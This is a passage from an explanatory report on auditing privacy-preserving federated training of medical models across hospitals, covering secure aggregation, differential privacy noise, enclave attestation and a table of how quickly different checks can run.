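The same protection prevents an auditor who relies on the coordinator's records from seeing what each hospital sent. If hospital B's laboratory changes its units and B sends −70 instead of 7, the total falls from 9 to −68. The auditor can see that something is wrong but not which hospital caused it. A smaller error might not be noticeable in the total.

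Federated training also creates far more releases to check. Brännvall and colleagues count the exchanged updates as repeated releases of a model. If staff took seven days to review each of 100 rounds, the reviews would add nearly two years to training, so the checks on each round have to be automatic.

The simplest remedy is for each hospital to check its own update before hiding it. The hospital can look for impossible values, limit the update's size, run a membership test on its own patients, and try the shared model on patients it has held out. Its own oversight body can inspect all of this. These checks provide evidence about that hospital's data and update, but outsiders have to trust the hospital to send the version it checked. If the hospital keeps the original update and gives the auditor its fingerprint when the update is made, the auditor can later visit and confirm that the stored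 copy hasn't been replaced. To confirm that the hospital sent the same update, the auditor would also need the secret numbers for that round.

Hospitals can also add random noise to summary statistics before publishing them. With a privacy budget (epsilon) of 1, the noise usually added to a count has a standard deviation of about 1.4, so a weekly figure of 4 missed patients would often be off by one or two. If ten hospitals each had 4 missed patients, the total would be 40 and the noise would have a standard deviation of about 4.5. The noise protects each patient's privacy, and the auditor can still see roughly which hospital has a problem. However, the statistics don't prove that a hospital counted correctly, and publishing repeated statistics about the same patients uses up more of the privacy budget.

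The coordinator needs checking too. *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026) warns that secure aggregation alone doesn't guarantee that the coordinator's server behaves consistently. It describes ways for participants to detect whether the server has added, dropped or changed an update. These methods can prove that the total is the correct sum of the updates the hospitals sent, but not that those updates came from sound data.

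Software can examine individual updates without showing them to anyone if it runs in a secure enclave, a protected part of a processor that hides a program and its data even from the computer's owner. Through remote attestation, the processor can produce a signed statement containing the program's fingerprint. Before they send any data, hospitals compare this fingerprint with that of the program they approved. The program could then check every update, name any hospital whose update looks wrong, and release only the total. In *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (2025), the participants themselves act as auditors by verifying these statements and storing evidence from them, which helps them detect the reuse of old messages.

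Attestation proves which program is running on which kind of processor, but not that the program is free of errors or that the hospitals' data are correct. *TENNOR* (2026), which describes a system for training neural networks in enclaves, lists other gaps. An attacker may learn secrets from the processor's timing or power use, or return the program to an earlier saved state. The finished model can still reveal its training data, so it needs the same exit check as any other model.

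O'Reilly plans to add this kind of protection to the isolated parts of supercomputers, so that an owner who broke the agreement still couldn't see the data. He also wants to extend it to computers in individual laboratories, but notes that these would have fewer layers of protection.

### What can be checked in seconds, days and months

The speeds below assume that the operator or hospital already has the software, staff and processors it needs. A fast check often covers less than a slow one. For example, Fang and colleagues' five-network check measures uncertainty, which they describe as only one dimension of oversight.

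| Achievable speed | Check | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds | Blocking a forbidden query or an impossible input | Catches only what someone has written a rule for |
| Seconds | Updating the privacy account during training | Needs differential privacy and correct code |
| Seconds | Checking a table for disclosure risk as a researcher produces it | Does not cover trained models |
| Seconds | Comparing a product's answer with those of other models | All the models may be wrong together |
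| Seconds | Verifying which program is running in an enclave | Says nothing about the quality of the data |
| Days | Reviewing routine results by hand | Reviewers' time |
| Days | Running a strong membership test on a small network | Processors, and the test's detection limit |
| Days | Detecting a change in inputs at a large hospital | Does not show whether accuracy has changed |
| Months | Running a strong membership test on a billion-parameter model with one processor | Processors |
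| Months | Detecting a 10-point fall in sensitivity when outcomes take 30 days | Number of events, and the effects of treatment |
| Months, often more than 24 | Detecting the same fall in a small group of patients | Number of events |
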